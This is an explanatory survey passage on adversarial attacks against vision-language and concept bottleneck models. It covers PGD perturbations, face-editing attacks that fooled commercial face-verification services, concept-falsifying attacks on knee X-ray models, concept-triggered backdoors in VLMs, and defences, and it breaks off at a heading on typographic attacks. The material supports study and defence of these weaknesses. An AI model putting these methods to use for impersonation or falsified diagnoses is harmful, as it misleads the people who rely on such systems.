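# Adversarial manipulation of the concepts in input images, and the wrong or biased outputs that follow

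## How a vision-language model reads concepts, and what an attacker can change

A vision-language model (VLM) relates images to text, either by scoring how well the two match or by writing text about an image. When given a photograph and a question, it answers based on the concepts it reads in the picture. A concept is a property that people can name, such as an object (a dog), an attribute (old age), a person's identity, a brand or a written word. An attacker who supplies the image can alter it so that the model reads a target concept of the attacker's choosing instead of the source concept, which is what the image really shows. The model then describes, judges or redraws the image as if it showed the target concept.

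These attacks happen at inference time, while the model is in use. The attacker changes the image but not the model's weights or training data, and the question often comes from an unsuspecting user. The attacks grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs almost indistinguishable from ordinary ones that a classifier gets wrong. Researchers have studied these since 2013. Because a VLM isn't limited to a fixed list of labels, as classifiers of that period were, an attacker can target nearly anything that has a name.

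### From a picture to a choice

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), is the simplest VLM to analyze. It consists of an image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Each list is a vector called an embedding. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on images paired with texts. In each batch, training raised the similarity of every image to its own text and lowered its similarity to the other texts. As a result, images and texts with similar meanings lie close together in one shared space.

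"Close" has an exact meaning here, cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors do not affect it.

To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes each candidate label into a short text, typically "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder produces one vector per label. CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image and each text, multiplies it by a scale factor, and applies a softmax, which raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by their total, so that the resulting shares add up to one. Training sets the scale factor, which is capped at 100, and the code page for OpenAI's *CLIP* describes the model's output as cosine similarities times 100.

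Suppose a photograph of a dog scores 0.27 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat". Scaled, the scores are 27 and 25, and the share for "dog" is

e²⁷ / (e²⁷ + e²⁵) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

So CLIP gives "dog" about 88%. Without the factor of 100, the same scores would give it 50.5%. Swapping the two scores gives "cat" 88%, although each score moves by only 0.02. Moving each score slightly more than 0.01 toward the other is enough to make "cat" the winner. The image's embedding lies about 74.3 degrees from "dog" and 75.5 degrees from "cat", a difference of a little over one degree.

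Margins in real examples are similar. In a worked example from OpenAI, CLIP receives a diagram and the labels "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and assigns 99.3% to the correct label and 0.4% to "a dog". Inverting the softmax shows that the image's cosine similarities to these two labels differ by only about 0.055. In another example, "snake" beats "turtle" by 65% to 12% on a difference of about 0.017. A difference of 0.02 is therefore less trivial than it looks on a scale from −1 to 1, since even mismatching a diagram with "a dog" lowers the similarity by only 0.055. A small shift is enough to change the label, but whether an attacker can produce it depends on how the encoder responds to changes in the pixels.

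### From the encoder to an assistant

CLIP only chooses among texts it is given. An assistant that writes its own answers needs a language model, and the usual design feeds the image encoder's output into one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the early open assistant LLaVA this way, using a CLIP encoder and the language model Vicuna. The encoder g turns the image X into a grid of feature vectors, Z = g(X). A trained matrix W maps each feature vector to the length of the language model's word vectors, H = W · Z. The resulting vectors in H, called visual tokens, enter the language model alongside the tokens of the question and carry all the information it receives from the image.

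Liu and colleagues kept CLIP's weights frozen when they trained LLaVA. They trained W alone on 595,000 image–caption pairs, then W and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples. LLaVA's encoder is therefore identical to a CLIP encoder that anyone can download, so an attacker can study it without running LLaVA. However, LLaVA uses the grid of features, not the single embedding that CLIP compares with texts. The same layers produce both, so an image that shifts one will usually shift the other, though the two shifts may not carry the same meaning.

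Newer open assistants keep this design, but their encoders no longer match the public versions exactly. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that starts from SigLIP 2, a more recent CLIP-style encoder, and uses a small network to merge each 2×2 block of features into one visual token. Its developers first trained only this merger, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained the whole model on about a trillion more. The SigLIP 2 that an attacker can download is therefore similar to the encoder inside Qwen3-VL, but not identical. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three different levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. An attack that corrupts only the encoder's final output would affect some of these added features less, but whether that protects the model would need to be tested.

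Encoders of this family are still the common choice. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a CLIP-style first stage of training for the encoder in Qwen2.5-VL, and *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) lists a SigLIP-style encoder in Google's Gemma 3. Variants of SigLIP 2 hold the top nine places in the ranking in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Even Qwen3.5, which was trained on text and images from the start, converts images into visual tokens through a vision encoder, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). The makers of the leading closed assistants publish little about their designs, so it is an assumption that those systems use similar encoders.

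### What researchers mean by a concept

*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that the definition of "concept" varies across the literature, and by default uses the word for any notion that natural language can describe, such as "fluffy ear". Work on manipulated images uses the word in three senses, which differ in who or what decides whether an image contains the concept.

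In the oldest usage, a concept is an attribute that annotators have labelled. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes models that first predict such attributes and then derive the answer from them. The attributes were 112 yes-or-no features of birds, such as wing colour and beak shape, and ten clinical variables for knee X-rays, such as bone spurs. These labels are definite but can be noisy. Koh and colleagues found the bird labels noisy enough to replace them with a majority vote for each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them.

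A second way to use CLIP requires no labeling. The text encoder turns any phrase into a vector, and the concept is the direction of that vector. An image contains "elderly" to the degree that its embedding points in the same direction as the text's. An attacker can therefore get a target just by typing a phrase. This target is less precise, though, because the direction depends on the wording and may include whatever tended to accompany the word in the training data.

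Other researchers look for concepts inside the network, as single units or features that respond to one thing. Raw neurons are poor candidates because the same neuron can respond to unrelated objects. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes CLIP neurons that fire for both mobile phones and rulers, for example. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites the encoder's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features tend to be purer than neurons. The study scored purity by how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. When 71 people judged which of two sets of images was more uniform, their choices matched the score 79% of the time.

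In the same study, researchers inserted the autoencoder into LLaVA just after the image encoder, set one feature to a chosen value at every visual token, and converted the result back for the unmodified language model to use. This made the concept appear in the generated text or disappear from it. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) did something similar with a modified encoder, turning off the features for the true label and turning on those for another, so that "dog" became "cat" in the generated text. It picked the features using the text encoder, which links the internal sense of "concept" to the textual one. Neither experiment is an attack, since an outsider cannot set a feature directly, but both show that a change in the encoder's output can be enough to change what the language model writes. They don't show that every concept can be controlled this way. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with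 sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) could steer only 10–15% of the neurons and features they examined.

An attack depends on a mismatch between the concepts a model encodes from an image and the concepts people see in it. For example, the CLIP embedding of an altered portrait may point strongly towards "elderly" while any annotator would still label the face as young.

### Three ways to change a concept

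The most direct method is to edit what the image depicts. An attacker can age a face, add glasses to it or change the colour of a bird's wing, by hand or with an image generator. A human observer sees a different picture, though it may look natural. If the model then labels an artificially aged man as elderly, it has read the edited picture correctly, even though the picture misrepresents him. The model makes an error when the edit causes it to answer wrongly about something the edit didn't change. For example, two photographs of the same person still show the same person after glasses are added to one of them, so a model that no longer matches them is wrong. Identifying such errors therefore requires checking that the edit left the rest of the image unchanged, which is not easy with a generated image.

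An attacker can more easily leave the object as it is and add a cue, such as a word or a logo, on or beside it. Using written words as the cue is called a typographic attack. For example, if a note on a dog's collar reads "cat", a person sees a dog and a note. A model that answers "cat" when asked which animal is in the picture is wrong, because it has relied on writing that has no bearing on the question. If the question were what the note says, "cat" would be correct. Logos are harder to judge because a logo is often good evidence. A luxury maker's mark on a cheap watch deceives people too, and a model that it fools has arguably reasoned as a buyer would, but the same mark on someone's shirt is not evidence of how competent the wearer is.

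The attacker can instead add a faint perturbation, a pattern of tiny pixel changes computed for the attack, which leaves the picture looking the same to an observer. Calling the model's answer wrong then relies on a convention, stated by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, that an altered image close to the original should have the same true label. This is hard to dispute when nobody can tell the two images apart. The convention gets weaker as the changes grow, because closeness is measured as a number that may not match how similar the images look to people.

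### Computing a perturbation

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. Each colour value in an ordinary image runs from 0 to 255, and a common budget is 8/255, which is about 3% of the range. Under that budget, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker can change all of them at once.

That last point explains much of the attack's strength. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. To a first approximation, the most an attacker can change a score within a budget of ε is ε multiplied by the sum of the score's sensitivities to every value, ignoring signs. With a budget of eight steps, an attacker can close the gap of 0.02 between "dog" and "cat" if each value contributes, on average, less than 0.00000002 per step. The effects of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel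 out, so the attacker has to push every value in the direction that helps the attack, which can be computed when the encoder's weights are known.

The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update rule, which in slightly simplified notation is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

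Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and L is whatever the attacker wants to increase. In the example, L could be the similarity to "cat" minus the similarity to "dog", which starts at −0.02 and has to rise above zero. The gradient ∇L shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower L, and how strongly. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the strength, so every value moves by the same small step α. Then the projection Π moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit. In practice it also keeps values between 0 and 255. The program repeats this process, often from several random starting points within the budget. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. PGD takes many small steps, so it can adjust its direction as the gradient changes. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025)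 calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

Because PGD climbs L in small steps, it can stop at a local maximum that is lower than others. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters on two small image datasets, restarting PGD 100,000 times for some images. They found that the runs ended at many different perturbed images, but with very similar values of L and no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture has good experimental support, but it covers only changes inside the budget, which excludes edited faces and notes on collars.

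### What the attacker knows

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an attack by its goal, its strategy space (the changes the attacker may make) and the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights, and so can run PGD on the model itself. In a black-box attack, such as one on a closed commercial assistant, the attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients. Editing a face or adding a word needs no gradient, so these methods work the same way in both settings.

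*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) distinguishes two ways a black-box attacker can create faint perturbations. A query-based attack sends the model many slightly different images and uses its responses to estimate the gradient or the border between two answers. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a surrogate, an open model that the attacker controls, and then tries the finished image on the target. Transfer requires no trial runs on the target, but it works only if the two models fail in the same way.

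Perturbations computed on one model often fool others, at least in non-targeted attacks, where any wrong label counts. In 2016, Liu and colleagues took 100 photographs that five classifiers all labelled correctly. Perturbations computed on one classifier cut the accuracy of the others to between 5% and 39%. Planting a particular concept requires a targeted attack, which makes the model give a label the attacker chose. In the same experiments, perturbations computed on a single classifier almost never produced the chosen label on another. When perturbations were computed on several classifiers at once, a large share of the images did produce it, and some also worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data the attackers did not know.

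Those perturbations were large by present standards. They changed pixel values by a root mean square of about 23 steps out of 255, whereas a budget of 8/255 permits a change of at most 8. Much smaller perturbations fooled the model used to create them but transferred poorly to other models. White-box access remains an advantage even against models hardened against attack. On small colour photographs, the hardened classifier of Mądry and colleagues was right 46% of the time under the strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% under transfer attacks.

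### Wrong answers, biased answers and backdoors

A planted concept can make a model's output wrong or biased. One image is enough to show that an output is wrong, as when the model answers "cat" for a picture of a dog. Bias is harder to show because the question may have no correct answer. If a model judges from a photograph how trustworthy someone is, no single judgement is provably false. But an experimenter can show that the judgement changes when only a logo on the person's shirt changes. This takes pairs of images that differ only in the logo, and enough pairs to rule out chance, since a language model may well give different answers to the same question.

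Backdoors can produce the same outputs but call for different precautions. A backdoor attacker interferes with training to create a weakness, whereas an inference-time attacker has to find one that ordinary training left behind. The backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears. In the notation of *Phantasia* (2026), f(x) = y for a clean image x, but f(G(x, τ)) = y* once G has inserted the trigger τ, where y* is the attacker's chosen output. The trigger can also be a concept already in an unaltered photograph, such as a surfboard. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models to insert a planted phrase whenever the chosen concept appeared. This attack requires access to the training data and the training pipeline.

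## 2019 to 2022: edited attributes and attacks on concept bottleneck models

In 2019, two research groups used face-editing models to attack recognition systems. These models can change one attribute of a portrait, such as age or hair colour, and the attacker searches for an edit that makes the recognition system err. The targets were classifiers and face-matching systems, so the attacker could change a label or a match but not a written answer. By 2022, researchers were attacking concept bottleneck models, which list the concepts they find in an image, and showed that an attacker can falsify that list while the final answer stays correct.

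### Searching over the controls of a face editor

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a classifier that sorted celebrity portraits into men and women. Their editing model G takes a portrait x and a short list of numbers a, one per attribute, and returns the edited portrait G(x, a). The attacker leaves the weights of the editor and the classifier f alone and adjusts only the numbers in a, in order to minimize

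L(a) = max( 0, f(x̃)ᵢ − maxₜ≠ᵢ f(x̃)ₜ ), where x̃ = G(x, a)

Here i is the original label and f(x̃)ₜ is the classifier's score for label t. L measures how far the original label's score exceeds the highest score among the other labels, and it falls to zero when the two scores are equal. The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would make L zero before the attack begins. The attacker needs white-box access because the program traces the gradient of L back through the classifier and then through the editor to each attribute number. Unlike PGD, the search adjusts only one to six numbers, but each can visibly change the picture.

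Joshi and colleagues tried two editors. A Fader Network is trained to compress a face into a code that omits the attribute, then rebuild the face with the attribute at a chosen strength. AttGAN (Attribute GAN) doesn't require the code to omit the attribute, and instead uses a second classifier during training to check that the edited face shows the requested attributes. The table gives the gender classifier's accuracy on 500 edited portraits, and its accuracy when the attacker instead draws ten random edits per portrait and keeps the one that is worst for the classifier.

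| Editor | Attributes changed | After the search | After ten random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Network | Eyeglasses | 52% | 89% |
| Fader Network | Age | 35% | 96% |
| Fader Network | Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Fader Network | Eyeglasses, age, smile | 3% | 87% |
| Fader Network | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| AttGAN | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
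| AttGAN | The same five, plus eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

The classifier labeled 99.7% of unedited portraits correctly (an appendix gives 95.6%). Random Fader Network edits lowered its accuracy only slightly, so it generally copes with edited faces, and the search finds the edits that cause errors. The search did no better than ten random tries with AttGAN, and much worse with five attributes, so those two results are poor evidence for the method.

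Combinations of three attributes did more harm than single ones. To explain why, Joshi and colleagues analysed a much simpler case, a linear classifier that separates two noisy clusters of points while an attacker adds a change built from k fixed directions. In simplified notation, they proved that

error rate ≤ exp( −(m − kCε)² / 2σ² )

where m measures how well the classifier separates the clusters, σ is the noise, ε is the perturbation budget, and C depends on the directions. The bound holds while m is at least kCε. It rises with the number of controls k, whereas the comparable bound for pixel attacks rises with the number of pixels. An attacker with three attributes to play with therefore has far less freedom than one who can touch every pixel, at least in this model.

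In the same paper, the best edit attack cut accuracy to 1% and PGD only to 26.2%. This seems to contradict the point above, but PGD's result probably reflects its settings. Its budget was 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 87% of the full range, which is enough to replace most of a picture. An attack with that budget should almost never fail, and another pixel attack with the same budget did cut accuracy to 0%. Because the budget was so large, the comparison doesn't show how well faint perturbations work.

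### Blending the original face with the edited one

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) attacks face verification, in which a model turns each portrait into an embedding and treats two portraits as a match if their embeddings are close enough. The attacker starts with a portrait of person A and tries to make the system accept it as a chosen person B.

An editing model called StarGAN first produces a changed copy of A's portrait, for example with blond hair. Inside StarGAN, each version of the portrait exists as a feature map, a grid of numbers from which the second half of the model, the decoder D, draws the picture. Call the two maps F and F_new. The attack blends them:

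x* = D( β ⊙ F + (1 − β) ⊙ F_new )

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and β holds a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every entry of the map. The attacker looks for the β that minimizes

L(β) = max( κ, d(x*, x_B) ) + λ · S(β)

where d is the distance between the embeddings of the blended portrait and B's portrait, and κ is the distance below which the system declares a match. Moving closer than κ earns nothing more. S penalizes weights that differ sharply between neighbouring positions, which would make the picture look patchy, and λ sets how much that matters.

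Qiu and colleagues tested the attack on portraits of 1,280 people, with 17 separate edits for each, mostly to hair colour and facial expression. On each of the four models, every portrait had at least one edit that produced the match. On one of these models, at a strict threshold where the system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000, a single edit worked 77% of the time, and all 17 worked for 20% of the portraits.

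The edit itself contributed almost nothing to these figures. StarGAN's edited portraits, before any blending, matched B in at most 0.31% of cases, and blending with one weight for the whole attribute succeeded 0.08% of the time on the same model. The attack works because β has thousands of separate weights, enough to carry a computed perturbation wherever the edit changes the hair or skin. SemanticAdv is therefore best understood as a perturbation that takes the form of an edit. Pale skin worked better than a slightly open mouth, from which Qiu and colleagues infer that the models are more robust to changes of local shape than of colour. But a change of skin tone also covers more of the face, so more of β's weights can affect the image, which may also explain the difference.

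The blended portraits also worked as a transfer attack on three commercial services. Face++ accepted 67.7% of them as the target person at a threshold of one false match in 1,000, compared with 56.1% for the best pixel attack, 4.2% for ordinary edited portraits and 2.0% for unaltered ones. The blended portraits succeeded less often on AliYun (36.5%) and Microsoft Azure (15.6%). Those that only just passed the looser threshold on the surrogate fooled Face++ 20% of the time, compared with 67.7% for those pushed well beyond it.

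### Does the true label survive the edit?

All these success rates assume that the edited picture still deserves its original label, which needs checking when anyone can see the change.

The assumption that edits leave the correct label unchanged is shaky for the gender classifier. Annotators would use some of the edited attributes, especially the moustache, to judge gender. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that the editing models don't separate attributes cleanly, so an extreme change to "nose shape" may alter the rest of the face. The search could set an attribute anywhere from −3 to 3, although the training photographs are labelled only for whether it is present or absent. Joshi and colleagues did not ask people to relabel the edited images. Some of the recorded errors may therefore be correct classifications of a changed face, and the true error rate could be lower than the rate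 in the table.

Editing an attribute is less likely to change the correct label when that label is a person's identity, because dyed hair does not turn one person into another. But the blending is designed to move A's portrait towards B's, and the changes become visible at strict thresholds. In a user study by Qiu and colleagues, 77 people saw an original and an attacked portrait for two seconds and picked the one that looked more reasonable. They chose the attacked portrait 45% of the time at the looser threshold and 39% at the strictest; 50% would mean that they could not tell the difference. For a pixel attack at the strictest setting, they chose the attacked portrait 30% of the time. The study measured how natural the pictures looked, but did not test whether participants would still have recognized A or would have taken the face for B's.

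The clearest case involves a street scene rather than faces. Qiu and colleagues inserted a car next to a pedestrian, and a model that labels every region of the picture stopped marking the pedestrian, who was still in plain view. This is plainly an error, even without a survey to confirm it, but the paper presents it as an example and gives no success rate.

Visible edits also exceed the perturbation budget that standard defences are designed for. Qiu and colleagues trained a classifier to identify ten people, using PGD images with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 46.7% under PGD but 10% under SemanticAdv. The exact figures mean little with so few people, but the gap is expected because the training did not include changes this large.

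### Changing the reasons and keeping the answer

The attacks on faces used concepts to change the label. A concept bottleneck model outputs the concepts as well as the label. Koh and colleagues designed such models so that experts could inspect and correct the concepts. A doctor who disagrees with a severity grade, for example, can check which findings led to it. The model is f(g(x)), where the network g scores the concepts in the image x and the network f predicts the label from those scores alone.

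Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, attacked those findings. Their attacker adds a faint perturbation δ that changes the concepts as much as possible under two constraints. The perturbation has to stay within the budget ε, and the label has to stay the same:

argmax f(g(x + δ)) = argmax f(g(x))

Unlike ordinary attacks, which change the label without regard to the concepts, this attack changes the concepts and keeps the label fixed. This makes it harder to notice, since anyone who checks only the label will find nothing wrong.

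Let γ be the score at which the model counts a concept as present, P the targeted concepts that are present in the original image, and A the targeted ones that are absent. The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The attacker maximizes one of three counts:

- Erasure: Σ over j in P of 1[ gⱼ(x + δ) < γ ]
- Introduction: Σ over j in A of 1[ gⱼ(x + δ) ≥ γ ]
- Confounding: Σ over j in P of 1[ gⱼ(x + δ) < γ ] + Σ over j in A of 1[ gⱼ(x + δ) ≥ γ ]

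Erasure deletes true concepts, introduction adds false ones, and confounding does both at once. In the paper's printed confounding objective, both sums run over the present concepts. This must be a mistake, and the second sum has to run over the absent concepts, as the accompanying text says. Every concept is always on one side of the threshold or the other, so the printed total would be the same for every perturbation and there would be nothing to maximize.

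A count that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so in practice the program works on the concept scores instead. It also adds a term that rewards keeping the original predicted label, and it stops if that label changes or the budget runs out.

Sinha and colleagues give the example of a knee X-ray. The model grades the severity of arthritis, and one of its concepts is the growth of bone spurs on the outer side of the thigh bone. After the attack, the model's value for these spurs is very high, but the severity grade is unchanged and the X-ray looks the same. The grade may stay the same because the perturbation also shifts other concepts in ways that cancel out, or because f gives the spurs little weight. Sinha and colleagues warn that a doctor might prescribe drugs or even surgery for a problem that does not exist. No doctors took part in the experiment, so that consequence is hypothetical.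 But the attack does remove a safeguard, because the doctor would be consulting the concepts to catch the model's mistakes.

### How often the attacks worked

Sinha and colleagues used three datasets. ConceptMNIST contains handwritten digits with 12 concepts, ten for the digit's identity and two for curved and straight lines. The other two, which Koh and colleagues also used, are CUB (bird images) and OAI (knee X-rays). Sinha and colleagues drew 500 test images from each dataset and skipped those where the model got the label or too many concepts wrong.

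They also compared ways of training the model. Sequential training fits g to the concept labels, freezes it, and then fits f. Joint training fits both at once, so errors in the final label also change how g predicts the concepts. Their hybrid method trains g alone for the first half of training and both networks for the second. The table covers erasure and confounding. On ConceptMNIST and CUB, an erasure succeeds when the concept's score falls below 0.5. On OAI, where concepts are quantities, it succeeds when the value changes by more than 2. For confounding, similarity is the number of concepts that appear both before and after the attack, divided by the number that appear at either time. Lower similarity means a more successful attack. "Robust" refers to a defence explained below.

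| Training | Erased, ConceptMNIST | Erased, CUB | Erased, OAI | Similarity, ConceptMNIST | Similarity, CUB | Average change, OAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% | 0.44 | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Robust, joint | 22% | 32% | 5% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.0058 |
| Robust, hybrid | 18% | 23% | 1% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.0019 |

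Attacks that ignored the concept scores rarely erased concepts, succeeding 4% of the time on ConceptMNIST, 1% on CUB and never on OAI. On CUB's bird images, introducing false concepts was harder than erasing true ones. In the jointly trained model, the introduction attack added 33 false concepts for every 100 true ones, and 92% of the true ones remained. On ConceptMNIST, it added 114 per 100. Most of the concepts available there name a digit, so a model could label an image "4" while also predicting the concept for 7.

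It is hard to judge how faint these perturbations were because the paper gives budgets of 30 for ConceptMNIST, 0.2 for CUB and 10 for OAI without a common unit. If CUB pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the attack's formula implies, 0.2 corresponds to 51 steps out of 255, over six times the usual budget of 8. Doubling the CUB budget to 0.4 raised erasure on the jointly trained bird model to 99%, but Sinha and colleagues concede that perturbations start to become noticeable at larger budgets.

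### Why joint training was more fragile

Erasure attacks succeeded more often against jointly trained models than sequentially trained ones on all three datasets, and introduction attacks did so on both datasets where they apply. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the path from the label back to the concepts. In joint training, g can lower the total error by encoding in a concept score any pattern that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to the concept. A score for black wings might depend partly on the background in which a black-winged species usually appears. An attacker can then change the score by altering background pixels.

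Concept accuracy cannot fully explain the gap in erasure between the jointly and sequentially trained models, because the gap was widest on ConceptMNIST, where both had a concept error of 3%. A difference in accuracy may have contributed on birds, where the joint model got 13% of concepts wrong even without an attack, against 7% for the sequential one.

Sequential training was more robust than joint training in most of the tests. The exception was on the knee X-rays under confounding, where the sequential model's concepts moved by 1.06 on average and the joint model's by 0.57. False concepts would matter most in medical data like this.

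### What robust training recovered

Sinha and colleagues' defence, Robust Concept Learning, adapts training on attacked images. An inner loop uses PGD steps to alter each training image so that the model's concept predictions are as wrong as possible. In the outer loop, the model learns to predict the label and concepts from the original image, and the correct concepts from the perturbed one. Sinha and colleagues argue that even a large set of images of birds with black wings lacks many combinations of size, shape and pose, and that an attacker can alter an image so that it falls into one of these gaps. Training on the perturbed images fills some of them.

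Combined with hybrid training, this cut erasure from 59% to 23% on birds and from 54% to 1% on knees. The results for introduction on birds are less certain because the paper reports 23% in one table and 7% in another for the same model and budget. The figure for the undefended hybrid model was 31%, so the gain could be modest or large.

The defence raised label errors on bird images from 21% to 28% and concept errors from 11% to 18%. It also trains against the kind of perturbation used to test it, so the test doesn't show how well it would work against a different kind.

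### Repairing concepts with rules

In *Factor Graph-Based Interpretable Neural Networks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) retrained concept bottleneck models on one type of perturbation and attacked them with another. At a perturbation strength of 32, a retrained model's concepts scored 59.6 out of 100 for satisfying a set of logical rules under the familiar perturbation, but 39.7 under the unfamiliar one. A model without the extra training scored 39.4, so retraining gave no protection against the unfamiliar perturbation at that strength.

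Their alternative checks the concepts while the model is in use. A factor graph, a network that links variables through the rules they should obey, records which concepts go together, which exclude each other, and which belong to each label. A model that labels an image "dog" and lists "wings" among its reasons breaks such a rule. The method rates a list of concepts C, given the label y, by

P(C | y) = exp( Σ wᵢψᵢ ) / Σ over all possible lists of exp( Σ wᵢψᵢ )

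where ψᵢ is 1 if the list satisfies rule i and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the confidence in that rule. Even unattacked images break a few rules, so the method raises an alarm only when P falls below a set fraction of its highest possible value. It then goes through the broken rules, tries switching the concepts involved on or off, keeps the switches that satisfy the most rule weight, and passes the corrected list to f.

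On birds, the method detected 98% of the unfamiliar attacks at strength 32 and raised the rule score to 92.1. The method optimizes that score directly, so concept accuracy is a fairer measure. Its concept accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 80.4% for the retrained model.

The repair assumes the predicted label is correct. This is reasonable against erasure, introduction and confounding, because those attacks don't change the label. But the bird models in these experiments labelled only about 62% of images correctly, and when the label is wrong, the rules change the concepts to fit the wrong species, which Li and colleagues list among the method's limitations. If an attacker changed the label, the repair itself would supply false concepts to match. The rules would also miss false concepts that are consistent with each other and with the label.

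### Whether a bottleneck makes a model weaker

Sinha and colleagues' results might suggest that naming the concepts gives an attacker something to manipulate. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) takes this view, arguing that the concept space is easier to attack because it is sparser than the space of images. However, Rasheed and colleagues found in 2024 that bottlenecks made labels more robust to weak and moderate attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out in *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) that both results can be true, because Sinha and colleagues' result concerns the concepts, while Rasheed and colleagues' concerns the label.

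Zhang and colleagues ran their own test with edited images, as in the 2019 work. They used an image generator with a concept layer, switched randomly chosen concepts on or off, and showed the new picture to an ordinary classifier and to a bottleneck model. On birds, the bottleneck model changed its label more often at every edit strength, but the difference was statistically significant only when five concepts had changed. On a dataset of ten everyday categories, neither model changed its label much. As with the earlier edited images, a changed label isn't always a mistake, because a bird with five of its 15 recorded features reversed may belong to a different species. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck shifts the sensitivity rather than removing it, which fits their mixed results better than a verdict for or against bottlenecks would.

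In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) calculates the smallest change to the concept scores that would alter the label. For a linear f, the shortest path from the true label y to a target label t runs along w_t − w_y, the difference between the weights that f gives the concepts for the two labels. In a test on 15 bird species, a change of length 0.46 was enough on average. The SPECTRA training method reportedly raised this length to over 4,200 while lowering accuracy by at most 2.2%.

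That figure cannot measure the distance to the nearest rival label. The model has 312 concept scores, each between 0 and 1, so two lists of scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the nearest rival label were 4,200 away from even one bird, every possible list of scores would produce the same label, and the model could not tell 15 species apart. The attack also changes the concept scores, which an outsider cannot set directly. Sridhar shows that a change in the scores requires a pixel change at least 1/L as large, where L limits how much the network can amplify a change. L can be huge in a deep network, which makes the guarantee very weak.

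### Edits aimed at vision-language models

The editors of 2019 offered a short list of attributes. Diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step, can redraw almost anything, and attackers can steer each step. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) describes a method of this kind, with the aim of shielding people's images from VLMs. Its main objective is to minimize

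L = −cos( E(x_adv), E(x_tgt) )

where E is a pretrained image encoder, x_adv is the picture being made and x_tgt is a picture of what the model should read instead. This is SemanticAdv's objective with a general encoder in place of the face matcher, so the target can be anything in a picture and not only a person. A text prompt, written by a captioning model, guides the denoising as well, and the method adjusts the layers that connect the words to regions of the image. In ordinary text-guided editing, the prompt tells the model what to change. Here the change comes from the encoder's gradient.

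*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes two related attacks. AdvDiffVLM, which it calls the first attack of this type on commercial VLMs, combines gradients from an ensemble of models at each denoising step and uses masks to spread the change across the image. The other attack alters the word-to-image connections inside the image generator Stable Diffusion. In tests of image search and question answering, it transferred well between CLIP and three other early VLMs, ALBEF, TCL and BLIP. According to the survey, a larger group of studies uses diffusion models only to generate images for some other attack, without computing gradients through the generation process. Those images may mislead a model, but they are not optimized to do so, unlike the nose edits by Joshi and colleagues.

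Matching a whole embedding pulls everything in the image towards the target at once, so the attacker cannot, for example, change a dog and keep the park around it. The attribute editors did not have this drawback. Researchers began working on replacing a single concept in large VLMs in late 2025.

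## 2021 to 2025: written words that override the object shown

A typographic attack requires only a word on a piece of paper, whereas the attacks on faces and knee X-rays required an image editor, gradients or both. Researchers at OpenAI described CLIP's vulnerability to such attacks in March 2021, two months after the company announced the model. They came across it while studying what individual neurons in the image encoder respond to.

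### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

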